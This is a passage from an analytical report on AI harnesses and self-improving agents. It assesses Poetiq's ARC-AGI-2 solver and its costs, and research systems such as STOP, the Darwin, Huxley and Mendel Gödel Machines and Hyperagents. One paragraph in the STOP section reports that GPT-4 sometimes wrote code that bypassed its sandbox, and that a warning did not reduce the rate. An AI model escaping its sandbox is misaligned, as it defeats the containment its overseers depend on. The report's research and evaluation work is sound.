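The configuration file that Poetiq (2025) released sets the model to Gemini 3 Pro and allows each solver ten rounds. Its settings suggest that the feedback covers at most five earlier attempts, ordered from worst to best. The harness can run one, two or eight of these solvers in parallel. They use the same prompts but different random seeds, so they are likely to write different programs.

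The harness then ranks the solvers' answers by vote, using selection code that Hale (2025) added to the repository. Suppose five of eight programs reproduce every example, and three of those give grid A as the answer to the puzzle while two give grid B. A sixth program gets one example wrong but also gives A, which adds a fourth vote for A. The last two programs fail on the examples and give other answers. The harness ranks A first, B second, and then the other answers. ARC allows two attempts at each puzzle, so it makes sense to list one copy of each answer before any duplicates.

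Voting is useful because a program can fit all the examples and still be wrong. If every example contains a single blue square, "move the blue square" and "move the smallest shape" may both fit, but they will give different answers when the final grid has two blue squares. There is better evidence for an answer when several independently written programs produce it than when only one does.

The system also decides when to stop, which TechTalks calls "Self-Auditing". On an ARC puzzle, an obvious time to stop is when a program reproduces all the examples. TechTalks also says the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. That figure probably describes one of the cheaper settings, because the eight-solver setting needs at least eight requests, one per solver.

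The solver does not apply what it learns on one puzzle to the next, so it refines its answers but does not improve itself. Any recursive improvement must have happened while Poetiq's meta-system was producing the solver.

### What Poetiq has kept private

Poetiq has not released the designer. It also has not disclosed how many rounds the search took, what the search cost, or how the designer compares with one that doesn't improve itself. The company did say, in a statement in Pulse 2.0, that recursive self-improvement produced the specialised ARC agents "in a matter of hours".

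That is fast, but that speed doesn't distinguish Poetiq's system from a fixed designer. A typical Meta-Harness search also takes a few hours, and its designer never changes. The figure also leaves out how many model calls Poetiq ran in parallel and how long its staff had already spent building the meta-system.

The published solver can't fill these gaps, because readers can't tell from its code how it was written, or whether a person or a system wrote it. People had already built similar loops by hand. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, describes two of them in its review of the year. Jeremy Berman's harness evolves a written description of the rule over many attempts. Eric Pang's does the same with Python programs and builds up a library of reusable pieces. Imbue (2026) later described another, which keeps a population of candidate programs for each puzzle and makes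 new ones by modifying those that score well. Since people have designed harnesses of this general kind, the solver's existence is not evidence that a recursive process was needed to produce it. These examples don't show, however, that Poetiq's engineers wrote the solver themselves.

### The verified ARC-AGI-2 result

Poetiq announced preliminary results on 20 November 2025. ARC Prize then ran the solver on its semi-private set of 120 puzzles, which it does not publish but does send to companies' servers when testing their models. It confirmed a score of 54 percent, compared with 31 percent for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

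TechTalks and AIgazine say the winning entry combined Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.1, but ARC Prize lists it as a refinement of Gemini 3 Pro, the only model in the published configuration. The right baseline is therefore the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone.

The 23-point gain amounts to about 28 puzzles. With 120 puzzles, luck would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about 6 points, or somewhat less when both systems attempt the same puzzles, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gain. The lead over Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for extended reasoning, is less certain because Deep Think scored 45 percent, which is 9 points or about 11 puzzles behind.

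Poetiq's result on ARC Prize's secret puzzles is better evidence than Meta-Harness's score on TerminalBench-2, where the search and the final score used the same tasks. Poetiq's designer could not have searched on the secret puzzles, and someone other than Poetiq did the scoring. Outsiders can't repeat that test, but they can run the code on the public puzzles, and Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) gives instructions for recreating the Gemini 3 results there.

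ARC Prize warns that a secret test set no longer rules out every advantage. While solving a puzzle presented only as arrays of numbers, Deep Think referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. ARC Prize believes such familiarity is helping models on both versions of the benchmark, but can't tell by how much. This mainly weakens claims about general reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro has the same training with or without Poetiq's harness, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the 23-point difference in score, though the harness may help the model make better use of what it has seen.

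A more serious gap is the lack of a control for compute. The harness spent about 38 times as much per puzzle as the model alone, and any sensible way of spending that money would probably have produced some of the gain. A simple control would have Gemini 3 Pro write programs independently until it had used up the same budget, then discard those that fail the examples and take a vote among the rest. If that scored 50 percent, Poetiq's design would account for only 4 of the 23 points, but if it scored 35, the design would account for most of them. Ding and colleagues ran a similar control for Meta-Harness, but ARC Prize did not need one because it was confirming the score and the cost.

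### Half the cost and 38 times the cost

TechTalks puts the solver's cost at $30.57 per puzzle, which ARC Prize rounds to $30 in one place and $31 in another. Gemini 3 Pro alone cost $0.81 per puzzle, and Deep Think cost $77.16. Poetiq advertised the result as a new record "at half the cost". This is true compared with Deep Think, since the solver cost about 40 percent as much. But the harness also made Gemini 3 Pro about 38 times as expensive to run.

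Cost per puzzle attempted can mislead when systems solve different numbers of puzzles. Dividing it by the share solved gives the cost per solved puzzle, which includes the money spent on failures:

| System | Solved | Cost per puzzle attempted | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 | $57 |
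| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $171 |

By this measure, Poetiq's harness costs a third as much as Deep Think and about 22 times as much as the model alone. But this average doesn't show the cost of the improvement, because the model would have solved 31 percent of the puzzles without the harness. On 100 puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro alone would cost $81 and solve 31, while with the harness it would cost $3,057 and solve 54. The 23 additional solutions would therefore cost $2,976, or about $129 each.

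The same calculation for Deep Think favours Poetiq more than the headline comparison does. Deep Think would cost $7,716 on 100 puzzles and solve 45, so each of its 14 extra solutions over Gemini 3 Pro costs about $545. Both systems use more computing on a Gemini 3 model to get more answers right, but Poetiq's harness did this for about a quarter of the price per extra solution. This is good evidence that controlling a model from outside can be more economical than buying longer reasoning from its provider.

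The comparison is less favorable to Poetiq against Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified at the time. That category evidently excluded the preview version of Deep Think. Switching from Opus 4.5 to Gemini 3 Pro with the harness would have cost about $173 for each additional puzzle solved. Poetiq also tried its harness on Opus 4.5 and reported similar accuracy to the Gemini version at about $60 a puzzle, roughly twice the Gemini version's cost. ARC Prize attributes those figures to Poetiq.

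None of these amounts includes the cost of finding the harness. For example, a $10,000 search would add $100 per puzzle if Poetiq used the harness on 100 puzzles, but one cent per puzzle if it solved a million with it.

### Public puzzles and the move to GPT-5.2

AIgazine reports that Poetiq's system had scored 61 percent on the public evaluation set before the verification. Its score fell to 54 percent on the semi-private set, as one would expect if the harness or the model were slightly better suited to published puzzles. But each set has 120 puzzles, so luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 points, and the semi-private puzzles may also be a little harder. The 7-point gap is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, though it is a good reason not to compare a public score with a semi-private one.

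After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Poetiq put the new model into its system and reported 75 percent on the public set, above the average human score of 60 percent. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the system used the model's highest reasoning setting and spent less than $8 a puzzle. The new score is fairly compared with Poetiq's earlier 61 percent on the public set, which makes the gain 14 points. Comparing it with the earlier verified score would put the gain at 21 points.

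Over a few weeks, the score rose by 14 points and the cost fell by about three quarters. The most important change was the switch from Gemini 3 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was much stronger on these puzzles by itself. Imbue notes that GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score of any model at the start of 2026, at 54.2 percent. An unchanged harness could have produced much the same jump, so these results don't show that the system was improving itself faster and faster.

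Poetiq's lead was also brief. Imbue reports that a newer Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent by late February 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 91.25 percent for the best competition entry that December.

### Beyond puzzles

ARC Prize describes the harnesses it had seen by the end of 2025 as domain-specific. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replies that the solver is specialised but the meta-system that makes such solvers is general. If so, the meta-system should be able to produce good harnesses for very different tasks.

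One such task is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts in many academic subjects. Few Tokens credits Poetiq with a state-of-the-art result there and attributes it to automatic prompt optimisation and newly discovered reasoning strategies. This would be a useful extension of the ARC work, because a refinement loop can test programs on the solved examples that come with each ARC puzzle, and the exam's questions have no such examples. ARC Prize lists checkable feedback as one of two conditions for reliable automation, along with a model that knows the subject well enough. A record is weak evidence for the harness unless the same model has also taken the exam without it, with the same tools and a similar budget.

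Poetiq's results on LiveCodeBench Pro, which the company reported in May 2026, include that comparison for several models. The benchmark consists of problems from programming competitions. Poetiq tuned one harness using only Gemini 3.1 Pro and then ran it with other models as well. The last column converts the gains into problems:

| Model | Alone | With the harness | Extra problems solved (inferred) |
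|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 90.9% | about 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.6% | 93.9% | about 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0% | 79.9% | about 49 |

The total of 164 problems is inferred from the percentages. Scores of 50.0, 79.9, 89.6, 90.9 and 93.9 percent all correspond to whole numbers of problems in a set of 164, and no smaller set fits all five. Gemini's baseline of 78.6 percent doesn't quite fit, since 129 out of 164 rounds to 78.7. It may have been rounded down, or it may come from a separate run on a slightly different set. By similar reasoning, the hardest category has only about 12 problems, so one more solution raises that category's score by about 8 points.

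The gains for Gemini and Kimi are too large to explain by chance. The GPT-5.5 gain is harder to judge, because the net gain of seven problems leaves out how many the harness failed that GPT-5.5 had solved alone. If the harness solved seven new problems and lost none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 64 comparisons. If it solved ten new problems and lost three, chance would do so about once in 11. A list of the problems each version solved would show the actual split.

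The source of the baselines also matters most for GPT-5.5. A public leaderboard score may come from a different reasoning setting, time limit or number of attempts than Poetiq used with its harness. Such differences could easily change a score by a few problems out of 164, but they are much less likely to explain Kimi's gain of 49 problems.

The most striking of the three results is that of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. With a harness tuned for a different model, it slightly outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. Gemini with the harness also slightly outscored GPT-5.5 alone. Each lead was only about two problems, but the harness clearly made up for much of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. It must also contain methods that are useful to more than one model. Changing the model does not test whether the harness would help as much on problems from a different source.

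### The harness and the designer

The ARC-AGI-2 and LiveCodeBench Pro results are good evidence that Poetiq's harnesses help. In both cases, the model's weights stayed the same, the score rose by a wide margin for at least one model, and models from more than one company improved. The ARC result was also independently verified. It is still uncertain how much of each gain comes from good design and how much from additional computing.

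There is also some evidence that the meta-system is general, though it is weaker. If one system produced harnesses for grid puzzles, expert questions and competitive programming, it can handle more than one kind of task. That is less impressive the more Poetiq's staff did each time. They might have supplied only a set of tasks and a scoring function, or they might have written new instructions for the designer and corrected its mistakes, as people did for Meta-Harness.

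The published results provide almost no evidence for or against the claim that the system improves itself. They are all scores for finished harnesses, and a very good designer that never changed could have produced every one of them. They also can't show a trend over time, because the benchmark, the models and the starting scores all changed between December 2025 and May 2026. Gains of 23 points on one benchmark and 12 on another therefore don't show whether the designer got better or worse.

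In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen compares studies by whether they include independent testing, controls for resources, tests of transfer and evaluation over several rounds. Poetiq has independent testing for ARC-AGI-2 and some evidence of transfer, since its harnesses work with models they were not tuned on. It lacks controls for resources, so how much the harness contributes is uncertain. It also lacks evaluation over several rounds, which weakens the recursive claim more because that claim depends on comparing earlier and later designers.

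Poetiq could compare an early version of its designer with a recent one, giving both the same starting point, without disclosing either version. It would run both on new tasks from an outside evaluator, who would see only the two finished harnesses and their test scores. Even if the recent version consistently did better, Poetiq would need a record of which changes the designer made and which its engineers made to show that the designer had improved itself.

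## Agents that rewrite their own code

Several research groups have published meta-systems that rewrite their own code, with enough detail for others to see what changed and what did not. Many are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that must prove a rewrite is worthwhile before making it.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with a problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. The program also contains axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its utility function u. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries candidate rewrites together with possible proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

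u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

A machine that keeps its current code continues to search, so the expected reward of keeping that code already counts any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The proof also accounts for later self-edits, because expected reward depends on how well the rewritten machine improves itself.

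Some rewrites would be easy to justify this way. For example, a short proof may be enough if a quick change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine must skip improvements whose value it cannot prove.

Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. In a language of 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long could get one part in 10^20. If that program needed one second to find a proof, the search could take 10^20 seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

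A harness around a language model also lacks the axioms a proof would need. The proof would have to predict how the model responds to a new prompt or tool, and nobody has a theory that does this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that works well in one setup but confuses the agent in another. Designers built on language models therefore make a change, test the result and use the score to decide what to do next. This is practical, but it gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

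### An improver that receives its own source code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this approach to a small program they call an improver. An improver I takes a utility function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Their hand-written seed improver asks the model for several better versions of s, scores each one with u, and returns the best. Since the solutions are programs and the improver is also a program, it can receive its own source code as s. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers. STOP runs an improver on n tasks and averages the utility of the solutions it returns:

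û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Each round applies the current improver to itself, with û as the goal:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

One improver that emerged after ten rounds kept the three best solutions instead of only the best one, and alternated between refining good solutions and trying riskier changes. GPT-4 also proposed standard search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. GPT-4's weights never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement.

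The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each string of ten bits has a label showing whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The solution must predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score across five independent runs rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement, as measured on fresh instances.

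Zelikman and colleagues then tried a successful improver from the fourth round on five other tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent, but on a version of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1. Both improvers began with the same initial solutions, so the later one did not benefit from a better start. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also examined 20 established works on self-improvement. Eight claim a better improver, but only STOP compares an earlier and a later improver from identical starting material. The STOP test used one selected improver, so it shows that STOP can produce a better improver but doesn't measure how often that happens.

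The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral, average performance fell as the rounds went on. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12 percent) improved performance by at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often wrong or too simple. For example, it proposed replacing random strings in a program, with a small chance of a change on each line. A short solution could still work after this, but the longer improver usually broke. Some faulty improvers returned the original solution, which stopped further progress.

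GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though it started with a higher score. With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65 percent and GPT-4 scored 61 percent, partly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solutions that ran out of time.

Self-editing also lets a program remove its own restrictions. GPT-4 made 10,000 attempts to improve the seed improver, and in about 0.4 percent of them it wrote code that bypassed the sandbox, the restricted environment for running the code. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

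*Gödel Agent* goes further than STOP in one respect, because the agent that does the tasks also rewrites its own learning algorithm. It edits itself while running. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that it keeps no archive of its earlier versions. *Gödel Agent* suggests that an agent may eventually lose the ability to rewrite itself, because each edit can make its program more complex, and a more complex program may take far more intelligence to understand. This idea has not been tested.

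### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, uses an archive to make bad edits less costly. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. The agent's tools, prompts and workflow are in a code repository that the agent can edit. Each of the 80 rounds produces a new agent as follows:

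1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than the parent's.

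An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent with a score of 50 percent and four working children has a weight of 0.10. An agent with a score of 30 percent and no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The rule favours agents with high scores but also those with few working children, because a weak agent may contain something useful. Weak agents did prove useful in the main run, where two ancestors of the eventual winner scored below their own parents.

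The best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, replace a specific piece of text, and make several attempts before asking a model to choose the best. The details of the code mattered as much as the idea. Li and colleagues point to two agents that both added finer-grained editing but scored 23.3 and 40.5 percent.

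The Polyglot figures also provide a check on overfitting. During the search, agents attempted only 50 of the 225 exercises, and the score on those rose from 14 to 38 percent. The final score of 30.7 percent covers all 225. If the results on the 50 search exercises were the same in the final evaluation, the score on the other 175, which played no part in choosing the winning agent, rose from about 14 to 29 percent. The search exercises therefore overstated the gain, but the score on the others still roughly doubled.

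### How much came from self-editing

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one version, the original agent made every edit, which made the system a fixed designer. Another version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third version kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
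|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed designer | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, even though the agents could still edit themselves. The fixed designer, which had an archive but no self-editing, achieved almost two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench.

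If the comparison is fair, self-editing accounts for the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The Polyglot difference is only five tasks out of 50, and luck would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about 9 points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its result was fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the fixed designer. The SWE-bench difference is less likely to be luck, because the strongest agents there attempted 200 tasks.

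A full run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, while runs with a fixed designer or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All had 80 rounds, and some of the extra spending resulted from success, since promising agents were tested more and better agents often cost more to run. The fixed designer's gains tapered off early, so another $12,000 might not have helped it much. But no run tested this, so part of the 11-point advantage could have come from the larger budget.

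The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct measure of editing skill. It was 51.3 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent when the original agent made every edit, possibly because better agents broke fewer of the agents they produced. However, the share was also 32.5 percent in the version without an archive, where agents edited themselves, so self-editing alone was evidently not enough to raise it. Self-editing may have helped only when the archive let the system return to a good editor after a bad change.

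The agents also controlled only part of the design process. They could change how they edited code, but o1 chose what to change, following human-written instructions. The rules for choosing parents, testing children and maintaining the archive stayed fixed, as did the models' weights. By this report's definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a self-editing designer, but it edits how it carries out changes more than how it chooses them. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason an agent could not diagnose its own failures, and *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that also improves itself on tasks other than coding.

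### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at editing itself. Zhang and colleagues see this link between the tests and self-editing as an advantage over STOP and *Gödel Agent*, whose test tasks may require quite different skills from editing an agent. The link is weaker in the Polyglot experiment, where agents used o3-mini to do the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit themselves, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the other.

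Wang and colleagues tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the best scores their descendants achieved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, the system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the best agent so far always makes the next edit, and the correlations were 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. An agent's score is therefore only a weak guide to how well its descendants will do, and a search that relies on it will often develop the wrong agent.

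Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected score of the best agent in that clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over every a′ in the final clade of a

Here U(a′) is an agent's true success rate. Since the final clade does not exist yet, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP from the tests so far:

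estimated CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

S is the number of tests that the agent and its existing descendants have passed, and F is the number they have failed. In the following invented family tree, A and B are the parents, and each has two children:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Own score | Score of whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 30 of 60, or 50% |
| A's first child | 9 of 20 | 45% | 45% |
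| A's second child | 9 of 20 | 45% | 45% |
| B | 9 of 20 | 45% | 48 of 80, or 60% |
| B's first child | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% |
| B's second child | 28 of 40 | 70% | 70% |

Agent A is a better coder than agent B, but A's children are both worse than A, while B's are both better than B. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A about twice as likely as B to be the next parent, although B has the higher lineage score. B's second child has the highest lineage score, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably edit that agent before A or B.

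The second child also has more influence on B's lineage score because it took 40 tests instead of 20. The Huxley-Gödel Machine deliberately gives more tests to agents that are doing well, which pulls the average towards the best members of each lineage. This brings the score closer than a plain average would to CMP, which is defined by the best member.

The system chooses an agent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw, which is not always the one with the highest estimate. The distribution is wide when a lineage has few tests, so a little-tested lineage is still picked occasionally. In a choice between A and B alone, B would win nearly nine times in ten. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

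The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, even if the agent fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns tests one at a time and creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

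Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every self-edit uses the same amount of resources, and that finding proofs uses none. The last assumption removes the main practical obstacle to a Gödel machine. The real system also has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem gives a reason to measure lineage but does not guarantee good edits.

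### Accuracy and CPU hours

Wang and colleagues ran all three systems from the same initial agent with a limit of 800 tests. The initial agent solved 40 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3 percent of the Polyglot tasks.

| System | SWE-bench score | CPU hours | Polyglot score | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
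| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the CPU hours of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. Its lead in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in time, because 3.3 points on the 60 SWE-bench tasks is only two tasks. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make the lead there two tasks as well.

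Lineage scoring may not be responsible for most of the time saved, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine also starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free and can stop testing weak agents early. Isolating the effect of lineage scoring would require running the same system with lineage scores and with agents' own scores, changing nothing else.

The correlations provide more direct support for lineage scoring. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimates correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant. Both figures are weighted toward estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.87. Each system's correlations come from its own family tree, so some of the difference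 between systems may reflect which agents each search happened to produce.

Even a perfect lineage score would not measure editing skill alone. A child inherits its parent's code, so a lineage can score well because its founder had a good harness, because its members edit well, or both. The distinction doesn't matter for finding a strong final agent, but deciding whether the designer has improved still requires comparing designers from the same starting point.

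A larger run is better evidence that the method can improve an already capable agent. With GPT-5 mini and 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified benchmark from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, a gain of 41 tasks. That gain is too large to attribute to chance in a single comparison, though the search used the same tasks as the final score.

### Learning from more than one failure

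The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines usually base each edit on a single failed task, although their archives hold many more. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the lineage score but adds two kinds of comparison. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

Such comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on ten features of its harness. Any of the ten could be at fault. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only three of those features, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those three. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of agents, narrowing the candidates this way makes a successful repair more likely. But if the failures have different causes, the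 comparison could direct the edit to the wrong place.

With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had reached 30.7 percent a year earlier, but with an older model that started at 14.2 percent, so the two results do not show how much the new comparisons contributed. Researchers, not the earlier agents, devised both these comparisons and the lineage score, and the agents cannot edit the part of the system that contains them.

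## Testing whether the designer itself gets better

A fair test of whether the designer has improved must start its early and late versions from the same point, because a fixed designer can also raise a task score, and a better designer may gain less when few easy faults are left. Experimenters can freeze copies of the designer from early and late in a run and give each the same starting agent, language model and number of attempts. Suppose the early designer raises the agent's score from 40 to 46 percent in 50 attempts, and the late one raises it from 40 to 55 percent. If the difference holds up over several repeats, the late designer is better, even if scores in the run that produced it had already levelled off.

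### Improvement@k

Researchers at Meta and several universities turned this test into a measure called improvement@k in *Hyperagents*, which they published in March 2026 and revised in November. A frozen designer D starts from a task agent A and may produce up to k new agents, building on A or on any agent it has already made:

improvement@k(D, A) = test score of A* − test score of A

A* is the new agent with the best score on a validation set, which is separate from the test set. In the example above, improvement@50 is 6 points for the early designer and 15 for the late one.

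The measure treats a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, though the second is usually harder to achieve. This matters little when both designers start from the same agent. A more serious problem is that k counts attempts rather than compute. Within a time limit, a designer may call the model any number of times during each attempt, so a late designer could show a larger gain just by making more calls per attempt. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its experiments did not match the amount of compute used.

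### A designer that can rewrite its whole program

The original Darwin Gödel Machine relied on agents getting better at editing their own code as they got better at coding, but an agent that learns to write better poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its code. The new system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), puts the task agent and the designer in one program and lets the designer edit all of it, including how it chooses what to change. In the first version, the task agent just sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. The designer has tools for running shell commands and editing files, and is prompted to modify any part of the code. It can also find out where earlier results are and how many rounds remain. The language model, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents from the archive are outside the program, so the designer cannot change them.

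The researchers ran DGM-H on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agent wrote formulas for walking forward, but in the test it had to write one that gets the robot's torso as high as possible. A formula that directly rewards height teaches the robot to stand tall, but the robot has to jump to score higher.

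Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives the median test score, with the 95 percent interval in brackets. With only five runs, these intervals extend from the lowest run to the highest.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed designer | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
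| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

On both tasks, the worst DGM-H run beat the best run with a fixed designer. If self-editing made no difference, all five DGM-H runs would come out ahead by chance only once in 252 comparisons, so self-editing clearly helped. But this control compares whole runs, so it cannot show why. An archive of different designers might produce better agents just because their changes are more varied, even if the average designer is no better than the first.

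The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger baseline. The researchers rewrote its instructions for choosing what to change so that they also covered tasks other than coding. DGM-H's median score was higher by 0.12 in paper review and 0.024 in reward design, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs of each system, only a very consistent difference would be significant, so the result does not show that the two are equally good. It also does not settle whether self-editing works better than instructions written by an engineer. DGM-H had a visible advantage in the robot task, where its agents almost always made the robot jump, while those of the hand-customised system often only made it stand tall.

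DGM-H raised the score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain of about 18 percentage points. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, which was built for coding, gained about 17 points with the same models and number of rounds. The more general DGM-H therefore matched the original but did not clearly surpass it.

### Starting from zero

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review makes the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its replies were not in the required form, and the underlying model may have been able to judge papers reasonably well. About half the papers had been accepted, so an agent that always answered "accept" would score about 0.5. One DGM-H agent accepted 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time. An agent could therefore get roughly 0.5 of the final 0.710 just by giving valid answers, but needed some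 ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones to get the other 0.2.

The evaluation procedure increased the effect of the formatting fault on scores. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right received no further evaluation on either task and scored zero on the rest. A designer could therefore improve the reward formulas and get little credit for it while the reviews were still malformed. This may partly explain why the fixed designer also did worse on the robot task.

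It is still surprising that the fixed designer usually failed to correct the format in 100 rounds. Its prompt did not tell it to study the results, though an engineer could have added that instruction in a minute. *Hyperagents* describes the designer's early edits as "blind modification". The experiment shows that self-editing can repair a very bare designer, which is probably easier than improving a good one. By comparison, Meta-Harness gives its designer a written guide that people have already corrected over several short searches.

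### Moving a designer to an unfamiliar task

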